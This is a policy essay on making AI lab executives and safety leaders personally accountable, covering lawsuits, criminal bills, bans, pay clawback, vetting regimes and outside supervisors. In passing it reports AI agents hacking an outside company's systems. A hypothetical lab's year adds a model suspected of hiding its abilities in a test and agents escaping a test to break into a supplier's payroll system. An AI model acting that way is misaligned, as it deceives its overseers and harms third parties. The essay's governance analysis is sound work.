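In the most prominent lawsuit against a lab executive personally, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT in June 2026. According to his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the complaint alleges that they concealed serious risks and ignored warnings from inside and outside the company. The state is seeking damages in the civil case. Florida prosecutors are running a separate criminal investigation, which they opened after reading ChatGPT's conversations with the man accused of a fatal shooting at Florida State University.

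Uthmeier is seeking a judgment against Altman himself, whom he accuses of "utter disregard" for the danger to people's lives. He alleges that OpenAI's own documents had contained warnings since at least 2023 that its model could coach people to commit crimes, and that Altman overruled the safety staff, according to LBC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over AI safety*. The claim that Altman overruled them matters legally because American courts don't usually hold an executive liable just for being in charge, but they can if he personally directed or took part in the wrong.

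In late September, Florida asked for a temporary injunction. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) lists six orders the state wants, including a ban on developing new models without independent safeguards and approval. None would remove Altman from his job. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

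Families have sued Altman too. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, named Altman as a defendant in August 2025. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a nonprofit sued OpenAI under California's computer crime and unfair competition laws over hacking by the company's AI agents. OpenAI is contesting the case.

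Companies generally promise to cover their executives' legal costs and buy insurance for much of the rest, which would make damages against an executive less of a deterrent. A personal lawsuit may do more by forcing the executive to answer questions under oath. Emails disclosed in the suit about who overruled whom would be useful to a future regulator, whatever the court decided about Altman.

### Prosecution under existing law

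American prosecutors can already charge an executive who lies to the government, as they did Geisen. The closest case in the technology industry is that of Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer. Hackers stole data on millions of people in 2016 while the FTC was investigating the company's security. Sullivan arranged to pay the hackers and hid the breach from the FTC. A jury convicted him in 2022 of obstructing the investigation and concealing a crime, and a judge sentenced him to three years' probation.

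Harm that an AI agent causes on its own is much harder to prosecute. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, has a clause on reckless damage. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) suggests that a company could face liability under it for switching off safeguards while leaving an outside connection, which describes OpenAI's July 2026 tests fairly well. But the clause applies to someone who intentionally gains access without authorisation and then recklessly causes damage. If nobody at OpenAI meant its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, prosecutors would have trouble proving that the access was intentional.

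British banking law shows how a legislature might make executives criminally liable. Since 2016, a senior manager has faced up to seven years in prison for a decision that causes a bank to fail, if they knew of the danger and their conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected. Apparently nobody has been convicted. Prosecutors would have to show that one person's decision caused the bank to fail, and tracing a catastrophe to one approval at a lab would be no easier.

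American food and drug law goes much further. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president because rats had contaminated food in a Baltimore warehouse. Prosecutors had to prove only that he had the authority to prevent or correct the contamination and had failed to, not that he intended it. He was fined $250. A similar rule would make it easy to convict a lab's chief executive. But it seems fair only when the penalty is small and the precaution is well known, and neither would be true of a catastrophic AI accident.

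### The criminal liability bills of 2026

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would apply the federal hacking law to people or companies that knowingly run an AI agent which recklessly causes damage, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards on an agent that they knew, or had reason to know, could hack.

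The bill's sponsors describe its reach differently. Murphy said it would force the heads of big AI companies to develop responsibly "or face prison time". Hawley wrote that it would make "the corporations liable" and let prosecutors charge companies, according to an earlier MeriTalk report. Whether a chief executive could go to prison depends on whether "developer" includes the people who run the company. If it means only the company, prosecutors would need to show under ordinary criminal law that an executive had helped to commit the crime. Murphy's description therefore does not establish that the bill creates a new offence for individuals.

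"Had reason to know" is a low threshold for a crime, and every frontier lab would meet it, because each one tests its models for hacking ability and several publish the results. A case would then depend on which safeguards were reasonable. The head of safety would probably be the main witness, and perhaps a defendant if the bill reaches individuals, since her team would have written the report proving that the company knew. At least a lab couldn't avoid liability by not testing, because a court could still find that it had reason to know.

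*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had written rules. According to their summary, people who violate the bill's prohibitions, or try to, would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

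The proposal would punish people for carrying out banned development, not for safety failures as such. A junior researcher who continued a banned training run could go to prison, while an executive whose permitted model caused a disaster might have committed no crime. The definition of superintelligence includes systems that match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and some people would say that models already on sale do this.

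NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026) appeared before the sponsors had released the bill's text. Under the bill's summary, those chief executives could be jailed only if they broke the pause or the ban after it became law. In September, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass. If the current Congress doesn't pass it, the bill will lapse in early January 2027 and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

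Hawley's GUARD Act, on chatbots and children, is further along. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in April 2026. It would impose criminal penalties on "companies" whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encourage them to harm themselves (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). The committee replaced the bill's original text (U.S. Senate, 2025). Nothing in the sponsor's description or the bill's subject suggests a way to hold a safety leader responsible for catastrophic risk.

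Other proposals target companies and models. Uthmeier has called for criminal penalties on corporations whose chatbots engage in crime. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) offers a model bill that would make developers pay for catastrophes without requiring victims to prove fault. A bill that Anthropic supports would let a federal judge halt a dangerous model's release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*.

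Legislators understandably prefer to penalize companies rather than individuals. A company can pay for the damage, and prosecutors don't have to work out which person made the decision. Participants in the panel Keith reported on also warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent because its agent broke the law. But a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can accept most fines as a business expense, and very few executives would be as willing to accept prison.

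### Would bans work at AI labs?

Qualified people are so scarce that each ban would do more harm than it does in banking. This is a good argument against banning people for one error of judgement. It is much weaker when someone has hidden a test result, because even a brilliant evaluator isn't much use as a safety leader if nobody can trust her reports. A narrow order could also preserve most of the person's value by letting her continue to do research but not sign risk assessments or brief the board.

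A banned person could move to a rival if the ban covered only one company or the rival didn't know of it. A public register that labs had to check would deal with this cheaply. Moves abroad would be harder to prevent, because an American ban wouldn't bind a lab in Beijing or Abu Dhabi, and a government eager to catch up might welcome the recruit. Still, most of the leading labs are American, so a person who went abroad would have to leave behind colleagues, a large salary and possibly unvested shares. American and British regulators could also agree to treat each other's bans as strong evidence of unfitness, which would cover Google DeepMind's staff in London.

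Founders are harder to remove from control than employees. In 2018 the SEC asked a court to bar Elon Musk from running any listed company because of his tweets about taking Tesla private. He settled two days later, paying $20 million and giving up the chair of Tesla's board for three years. He remained chief executive, and few people would say he lost control of the company. A founder with most of the votes can also appoint a loyal successor and keep directing the company through them.

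Without limits on a banned person's voting rights, a regulator could ban a head of safety but could not effectively ban a founder who had told her what to write. American banking law partly addresses this problem by barring banned bankers from voting for a bank's directors. A similar rule for AI could transfer a banned founder's votes to an independent trustee until the ban ended. Courts and investors would strongly resist such a rule, and only very serious misconduct would justify it.

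Advisory jobs raise the same problem on a smaller scale. If a ban covers only named posts, a lab can rehire the person as a "senior adviser" who has the same influence but doesn't formally sign off on decisions. A better rule would prohibit particular activities, such as taking part in a decision to release a model or supervising the people who assess it. An adviser who joined the launch meeting would then be breaking the ban, whatever her job title. Investigators would need access to calendars and messages to prove a breach.

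The most serious objection is that good people would refuse the job. In October 2023 the SEC sued Timothy Brown, the head of information security at SolarWinds, for fraud after Russian hackers had used the company's software to get into government networks. A judge threw out most of the case in July 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025. By then Brown had been a defendant for two years, and other security chiefs had noticed. A safety leader at an AI lab, who might get other offers every month, could easily decide the job isn't worth the risk.

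A regulator can reduce this fear by limiting bans to dishonesty and deliberate or repeated disregard of danger, a standard close to the American banking test. It could also promise not to ban people for honest decisions that they explained in writing at the time. The regulator should have the same power to ban the chief executive. If only safety staff could lose their careers, sensible candidates would join the teams that build the models instead.

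### Deferred pay, clawback and limits on duties

When a company defers pay, it hands the money over years after promising it, and can reduce the amount if a problem appears in the meantime. Clawback means recovering money the person has already received. Deferral is usually easier because the company doesn't have to recover money the executive may have already spent. California, where most frontier labs have their main offices, also restricts employers from taking back wages they have paid.

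Deferred bonuses can be larger than a typical fine. Suppose a lab pays an executive a $500,000 salary and a $2 million yearly bonus, and holds back 40% of each bonus for four years, as Australia's rules for finance would generally require. After four years, $3.2 million would be at risk. A fine of 15% of annual income, the starting point in the TSB case, would be $375,000.

Barclays' decision to withhold Staley's deferred shares took the place of £700,000 of his fine. The bank didn't need a tribunal's permission to withhold them, but it acted only after the FCA had published its decision. A board that likes its chief executive might wait for an outsider to give it a reason before cutting his pay.

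Listed American companies must already recover some executive bonuses if they correct their accounts, whether or not the executive was at fault. The rule doesn't cover safety, so a listed lab that approved a model on the basis of a false risk assessment wouldn't have to recover bonuses under it unless the lab also had to correct its accounts.

Deferring a safety leader's pay in shares can defeat the purpose of deferral at an AI lab, because a leader whose shares will triple in value if the next model sells well has a reason to approve it. The lab could instead hold back a fixed amount of cash. Four years is probably long enough for many failures to come to light, given how quickly labs replace their models, though a stolen model might cause harm later.

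Management could also use deferred pay to keep people quiet, much as OpenAI once used departing staff's shares. To prevent this, the non-executive directors should decide on any reduction, and the contract should list the grounds, such as concealing results or overriding a safeguard without telling anyone. Reporting a danger to a regulator should never be grounds for a reduction.

A fine or a lost bonus means little to a founder with billions of dollars in shares. Limits on duties could matter more. A regulator could adapt Carrimjee's narrow ban, letting the founder continue to run the company but requiring an independent person to sign off on every release for two years.

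Such limits can also apply when a person moves to a new employer. After a data breach at Drizly, an alcohol delivery company, the FTC's final order in January 2023 bound both the company and its chief executive, James Cory Rellas. If he takes a senior post at another company that collects data on more than 25,000 people, he must ensure it has a proper information security programme. A similar order for AI could require an executive who had run tests without monitoring to show that any lab he joined in the next ten years was monitoring its agents.

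## Designing a vetting and removal regime for AI labs

No government yet vets the safety leaders of AI labs or protects them from dismissal. A legislature that wanted to do so would have to decide which posts to cover, who assesses the candidates, whether a regulator must approve them or is only notified, who must agree before a lab removes one, and what happens to those who behave badly. It could instead regulate the companies and leave staffing decisions to them, as the main American bills on frontier AI mostly do.

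### The choices

A law that defines the covered posts by their powers would stay accurate longer than one that lists them by title, because labs change their titles often. In July 2026 alone, OpenAI created one senior safety post and moved the holder of another to different work. Such a law would cover anyone who can approve, refuse or stop the training or release of a dangerous model, and whoever they report to. At most labs that would mean about five people: the chief executive, the heads of safety, security and research, and the director who chairs the board's safety committee.

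The law should also require labs to let their head of safety refuse a release. Otherwise a regulator might vet someone whom the chief executive can ignore.

A regime that covers only five people leaves out the researchers well below them who make many of the decisions leading to a release. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that there are potentially hundreds of these decisions, including which tests to run and which incidents to call minor. But vetting all of those researchers would require something like Britain's certification system, with its thousands of repeated assessments, so it seems better to make each of the five accountable for the staff below them.

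The lab knows the job, so it should assess its candidate first, as a British bank does. An outsider should then check the assessment, because a lab that wants a compliant head of safety can easily conclude that a compliant candidate meets its criteria. Tests of competence are weak in this field, so the outsider should spend most of the time on references, conflicts of interest and honesty.

The American rule for troubled banks looks like the best model for labs. A troubled bank must give 30 days' notice of an appointment, and the regulator can object. For labs, the regulator would need a reason to object, and if it did nothing the appointment would go ahead. Requiring approval would give the regulator more control but also more room to abuse it, while requiring only notice would let a bad appointment stand until something went wrong.

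The non-executive directors should have to agree before a lab removes a covered person. The regulator should not have a veto as well, because that would let a government keep a lab's head of safety in office against the wishes of everyone who works with her, and the lab could then blame the government for whatever she missed. Prompt notice to the regulator and an interview with the departing officer would provide most of the benefit of a veto.

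The regulator could reserve bans for dishonesty and for deliberate or repeated disregard of danger, and limit a person's duties for less serious failures.

### A promise, a contract or a law

A lab could promise most of this next week by publishing the names of the five people, what each can stop, and a rule that only the non-executive directors may remove them. Rosenbacke and colleagues want such statements to contain a name, a date, a number and a power to stop that somebody has used or tested. For example, a lab might write that its head of safety has held the post since 3 March, has refused two of nine releases, and last tested the shutdown procedure in May. If nobody has used or tested the power, the lab should say so.

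A board can withdraw a promise as easily as it made it, and it would be most tempted to do so when the head of safety refused to approve a valuable model.

A contract is harder for a lab to escape. The simplest option is the head of safety's own employment contract, which could entitle her to two years' pay if anyone other than the non-executive directors removes her. She could enforce this in court without any new law. The public would gain little if she took the money and left quietly, so the contract should also leave her free to explain her departure to a regulator.

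Labs could also sign a contract with one another or with an outside body. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that its strictest terms take effect only once a set number of labs have signed, so that the first to sign aren't at a disadvantage. Insurers, cloud providers and customers could make signing a condition of doing business with a lab. But the researchers accept that a lab facing a costly halt might withdraw, restructure, or move the work to another country.

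Bans are especially hard to arrange by contract. If five competing American companies agreed not to hire a named person, they could well break antitrust law, which treats agreements between employers not to hire each other's staff very severely. A statute could impose the ban lawfully and require former employers to give frank references, and it would bind labs that had not agreed to take part. But it would take longer to put in place and would give politicians some control over who runs safety at a private company.

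### An owner inside and a stop outside

Rosenbacke and colleagues focus on decisions rather than people. Before acting on any consequential decision, a lab would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they argued, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. The lab would add the outcome afterwards. The public would see a summary naming the decision-maker, but the challengers' names would stay confidential so that junior staff could object safely.

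This serves part of the purpose of vetting without an examination. The record gradually shows how the decision-maker uses her judgement, so nobody has to predict whether it is good. It would also make references far more useful when she moved to another lab. However, the proposal doesn't test whether she is fit for the job, so a lab could appoint someone incompetent and discover it from the record a year later.

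The second part of the proposal is an outside supervisor stationed inside the lab with an employee's access. The supervisor could stop the lab from starting a training run above a set amount of computing power, releasing a model above a set capability level, or letting autonomous agents operate outside a sealed test environment. All participating labs would pay into a common fund managed by an independent body. The supervisor would not report to the chief executive, and the lab could not dismiss them.

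Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's and compared the arrangement to bank supervision. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that a bank supervisor doesn't depend on the bank for pay and can escalate from questions to warnings, orders and eventually prohibitions. An evaluator who has only access and the right to publish lacks that independence and those powers.

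This is a good criticism. A chief executive also has little to gain from removing the head of safety if an independent supervisor can still hold the model back, so the supervisor solves a problem that dismissal rules only reduce. But somebody then has to vet the supervisor, whose mistakes could delay a harmless and useful model for months. The independent body would have five to seven members on three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove one. In a body of five, three members who protected each other would be very hard to remove.

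The funding is also fragile. No contributor could supply more than 20% of the money, so the body would need at least five, and with exactly five, one withdrawal would break the rule. Investment funds could also contribute, which would help. Three of the four researchers disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they might benefit if labs adopted it.

### Regulating the company instead

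Ball (2025) makes a strong argument in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* for regulating companies rather than individual models. Labs update their models almost weekly, so rules written for one kind of model soon cover the wrong ones. A company lasts longer, and an overseer can examine all its models and internal practices together.

This argument can extend to staff. A company that faces large penalties for unsafe work has a reason to find a good head of safety, and it can judge candidates better than any official could. The regulator then does not have to decide whether a candidate has good judgement about poorly understood risks.

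Whether a vetting and removal regime works depends on how much a lab loses when it gets safety wrong. A lab racing its competitors might reasonably prefer to appoint a compliant head of safety and risk a fine, because a strict head of safety would certainly delay it. The damage from a safety failure could also exceed everything the company owns, which is the most a fine can take.

Under Ball's proposal, a government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards. A lab could choose one of these bodies to audit it every year. In return, courts would not hold the lab liable when customers misused its models to harm others, unless the lab had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If the commission revoked a body's licence for being lax, every lab that body had certified would lose this protection, so careful labs would have a reason to avoid lax bodies.

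The proposal puts no duties on named people at the labs. Its ideas about individuals concern the private bodies' own staff, who might have to sell their shares in labs. Still, a private body could make vetting a condition of its certificate. If only some bodies did so, outsiders could eventually compare the results, though with so few labs it would take a very long time to learn much. Labs might also pick the body that asked fewer questions about their executives.

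The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, would require a lab with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed independent verifier to assess its safety practices. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the lab was keeping catastrophic risk acceptably low, which the bill defines as keeping a model's expected benefits greater than its risks. The lab would have 14 days to answer any recommendations, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge whether the answer was good enough.

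If the verifier decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, with renewals if the Secretary made a fresh finding each time.

The bill places few duties on named people at a lab. The lab must register three contacts, as in New York. A yearly audit must assess how the lab has designated and empowered the senior staff who carry out its safety framework, but the bill doesn't require the lab to designate anybody. The new Under Secretary for AI Security, who would write minimum requirements for the frameworks, might be able to require this by regulation. Anyone who willfully breaks an emergency order, or directs someone else to break one, could face ten years in prison, which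 is the bill's only serious personal penalty.

The bill is much stricter with verifiers, who must submit their assessors' technical qualifications, prove their independence from the industry, and have a responsible official sign each report as accurate and complete. A verifier can lose its licence if a lab it approved turns out to be unsafe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This gives verifiers a good reason to inspect labs thoroughly, and perhaps also to list every problem they can think of.

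Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would have each lab identify "the corporate officer primarily accountable" for carrying out its safety framework, a requirement the House bill omits. The company, rather than the officer, would certify its compliance every year. The proposal includes no test of the officer's fitness and no special protection from dismissal, though it would forbid retaliation against staff who report concerns in good faith.

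Anthropic turned the framework into a draft bill, which it has shown to members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as an early, private draft, so it is unclear whether the bill keeps the duty to name an officer. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that it posed an imminent danger of either losses above $1 billion or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

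| Proposal | Duties on people at the lab | Checks on the outside assessors | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's private governance | None | Possible share sales and limits on hiring from industry | Nobody; the private body can withdraw legal protection |
| FRONTIER Act | Three contacts; prison for willfully defying an emergency order | Licence, qualifications and signed reports | Secretary of Commerce |
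| Anthropic's framework and draft bill | One accountable officer in the framework; unknown in the draft | Registration in the draft; proof of independence in the framework | A federal judge, at Commerce's request, in the draft |
| Rosenbacke and colleagues | A named owner for each major decision | Independent pay and fixed terms | The outside supervisor |

The two approaches are more compatible than their supporters tend to assume. Britain's duty of responsibility applies to a manager only after the firm has broken a rule, so a law on individuals also needs a law on companies. One sentence could add Anthropic's accountable officer to the FRONTIER Act, and a second could require the non-executive directors to approve the officer's removal.

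### Who could run it

New York has already put its frontier AI office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), inside the state's Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises banks and insurers. DFS has experience holding senior people accountable for their statements. Since 2024, it has required a regulated company's top executive and its head of information security to sign a yearly statement that the company materially complied with the state's cybersecurity rules, or to identify where it didn't. That year, DFS also issued guidance on how banks should check the character and fitness of their directors and senior officers.

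The cybersecurity statement would be easy to adapt for AI labs. A lab's chief executive and head of safety could sign a yearly statement that the lab had followed its published framework, or list where it had not. The option to list failures matters because an executive who can only sign or refuse will usually sign.

So far, penalties over these signatures have fallen more on companies than on the people who sign. In 2022 DFS fined the cruise operator Carnival, which held state insurance licences, $5 million over security failures and incorrect certifications, and the company paid the fine.

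DIGIT has less experience of AI. It made its first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, only in September 2026, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. DFS staff who know about technology and cybersecurity were already working on the law, and the office planned to hire more people. A new research centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million in donations and capital, will help the office review the labs' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Labs will pay assessments to the state, so the office won't depend entirely on taxpayers.

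The office can't refuse a lab's choice of safety leader without a new law. But it might be able to use its power to write further reporting rules, outlined in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), to require a lab to report the departure of its head of safety within a week. The FRONTIER Act could remove even this option. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists New York's act among the state laws the bill targets, and a court might decide that a state fitness test is a forbidden outside assessment of how a lab manages catastrophic risk.

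Any regulator would have trouble finding staff, because the people who can tell a careful evaluator from a careless one mostly work at labs, used to work there, or hope to. An assessor may go easy on a former colleague, or on a candidate whose lab she hopes to join. Ball suggests limiting the proportion of staff who come from the industry, and Rosenbacke and colleagues want a waiting period before a supervisor can work for a lab. Both rules would reduce capture but also deter good applicants. A small permanent staff could instead handle references, conflicts of interest and records, and borrow two or three technical assessors for each candidate from universities or from labs where the candidate had never worked.

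Letting labs pay their assessors creates another route to capture. The House bill and Anthropic's draft would allow this as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. But an assessor would still know that a displeased lab could hire someone else next time. To counter this danger, Anthropic's framework suggests assigning highly rated evaluators at random, especially for high-stakes cases. Anyone who assesses a lab's people should be assigned the same way.

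### When the government dislikes the lab

If the law barred labs from releasing a model without an approved head of safety, an official could stop a lab's releases by not acting on its application for approval. She wouldn't have to show that any model was dangerous, or even refuse the candidate.

This worry has some basis in recent events. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026, CNA reports. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent the company an export control directive, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026). Anthropic halted access to two models and restored it on 1 July, after the department lifted the restrictions, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

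The department may have had good reasons, and no one's fitness was at issue. But the same department would license verifiers and issue emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act. President Trump has also dismissed calls to slow AI down as "negative forces". An official who shared his view could easily decide that a head of safety who wanted a slowdown lacked judgement.

State officials have political views too. When Governor Kathy Hochul announced Gilman's appointment, she accused the president of ignoring AI safety. A New York regulator might be tempted to find fault with an executive who had campaigned against the state's AI law.

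A judgment about someone's fitness is easier to misuse than a finding about a model, because fitness is vague and personal. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can fight a suspension in court, but a researcher whom a regulator has quietly described as unsuitable will probably withdraw, and nobody will see the reasons.

Two safeguards in Anthropic's framework would suit decisions about people. The agency could act only on a fixed list of violations, and it would have to treat labs alike. For individuals, the list might include lying to a board or regulator, hiding a conflict of interest, and obstructing an investigation. The law should expressly exclude a candidate's opinions about AI's dangers. Under the 30-day rule, a delay would count as consent, and a stand-in could do the job in the meantime. An appeal panel should rule within weeks, since a candidate who wins after a year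 has already lost the post.

The FRONTIER Act also tries to limit misuse of its powers. It would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still act on other grounds, such as export control. Courts could not review a provisional order before the final one, except on constitutional claims. One clause lets an order restrict work "by or with respect to particular persons". It is probably meant for dangerous users, but a Secretary could try to use it to keep a named executive away from a model.

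Giving the decisions to a commission whose members serve fixed terms would help, though less than it once would have. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission despite a law that allowed removal only for cause. Limits on what a regulator may decide are therefore more dependable than rules protecting its members from dismissal.

### One lab's year

Tarn is a hypothetical American lab with five covered posts, and it is large enough to need a verifier under the FRONTIER Act. Four things happen to it in one year.

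In February, Tarn wants to hire Colin as head of safety. His previous lab let him resign after finding that he had left two failed tests out of a summary for its board. In May, the head of safety refuses to approve a new model because two evaluators suspect that it hid its abilities in a biology test. In September, the chief executive proposes to merge safety into research and make the head of safety an adviser. In November, Tarn's AI agents escape from a test and break into a supplier's payroll system. Viktor, the head of security, had restarted the test after an unexplained crash.

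To keep the comparison fair, suppose that from March the head of safety is Amina, an honest and competent evaluator, whatever happened to Colin.

| Event | Published promise | Contract with an outside supervisor | Law on individuals | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colin's appointment | Tarn hires him | Tarn learns about the tests only if the contract covers references | His old lab must disclose the tests; the regulator objects | Tarn hires him |
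| Refused release | Amina's refusal stands if Tarn keeps its promise | Supervisor can hold the model | Only the non-executive directors can overrule her | Tarn can release the model unless Commerce finds an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Proposed removal | Directors vote if Tarn keeps its promise | Amina may lose her post, but the supervisor stays | Directors vote and the regulator interviews Amina | Tarn has no specific duty to tell anyone |
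| Break-in | Tarn writes its own account | Supervisor can halt the agents and see who approved the restart | Regulator can investigate Viktor | Tarn reports within 72 hours; any fine falls on the company |

The designs differ most in May. Under the FRONTIER Act, the model would probably go on sale, because two evaluators' suspicions would hardly prove an imminent catastrophe. The verifier's doubts would probably appear in a report some months later. The outside supervisor could hold the model back while somebody ran a better test. The law on individuals might not stop the launch, because the directors could overrule Amina in an afternoon. But they would have to put their names to the decision, and some would rather wait two weeks for another test.

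In September, the law on individuals helps Amina more than the supervisor's contract does, because the contract protects the supervisor and not her. The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit would cover whether Tarn had empowered its senior safety staff, but if the auditors had visited in August, they might not discover the change for nearly a year. The verifier could act sooner because it must file an extra report within seven days of concluding that Tarn's protections are no longer adequate.

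After the break-in, the law on individuals lets the regulator ask what a competent head of security would have done about the crash. Viktor should keep his job if he asked sensible questions and got wrong answers, but if he deleted the logs, he should lose it and be barred from the same job at a rival. Under the other three designs, a rival could hire him the following week. New York's reporting rule might not apply to the break-in, because the state counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, a condition the FRONTIER Act does not have.

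### Decisions and staff

Nobody has published a staffing estimate for such a regulator, so the figures below rest on assumptions. With five labs, five covered posts at each, and an average tenure of two and a half years, there would be ten appointments and ten departures a year. Each lab would have two incidents a year that deserve a first look, and two of the ten across all labs would lead to a full investigation of the people involved.

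| Work | Number a year | Staff days each | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking appointments | 10 | 30 | 300 |
| Yearly reviews, including an incident exercise | 25 | 10 | 250 |
| Refused releases that directors want to overrule | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| Departures, with an interview | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Extra work on disputed removals | 3 | 30 | 90 |
| First look at incidents | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Full investigations | 2 | 400 | 800 |
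| Ban proceedings | 0.5 | 300 | 150 |
| Total | 64.5 | | 1,730 |

At 200 working days per person, 1,730 days of work would take about nine people. Adding half as many again for managers, lawyers and computer security brings the office to 13. If each person cost $400,000 a year, the office would cost $5.2 million a year, or just over $1 million per lab. That is slightly less than twice the $555,000 salary OpenAI advertised for its head of preparedness.

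Checking appointments takes only 17% of the office's time. If labs only had to notify the regulator, and each notice took five days to read, the office would need about two fewer people. Cost is therefore a poor reason to choose notification over a right to object, and the danger of political misuse is a better one.

Faster turnover would add few staff: the office would need 17 even if all 25 people left every year. Longer investigations would add far more. If each took 1,200 days instead of 400, which is plausible given hostile lawyers and millions of lines of agent logs, the office would need 25 staff. Serious incidents also won't arrive at a steady two a year, so an office of 13 would be idle in some months and overwhelmed in others. It would need the right to borrow investigators at short notice, which is a practical argument for New York's choice, since DFS already employs bank investigators.
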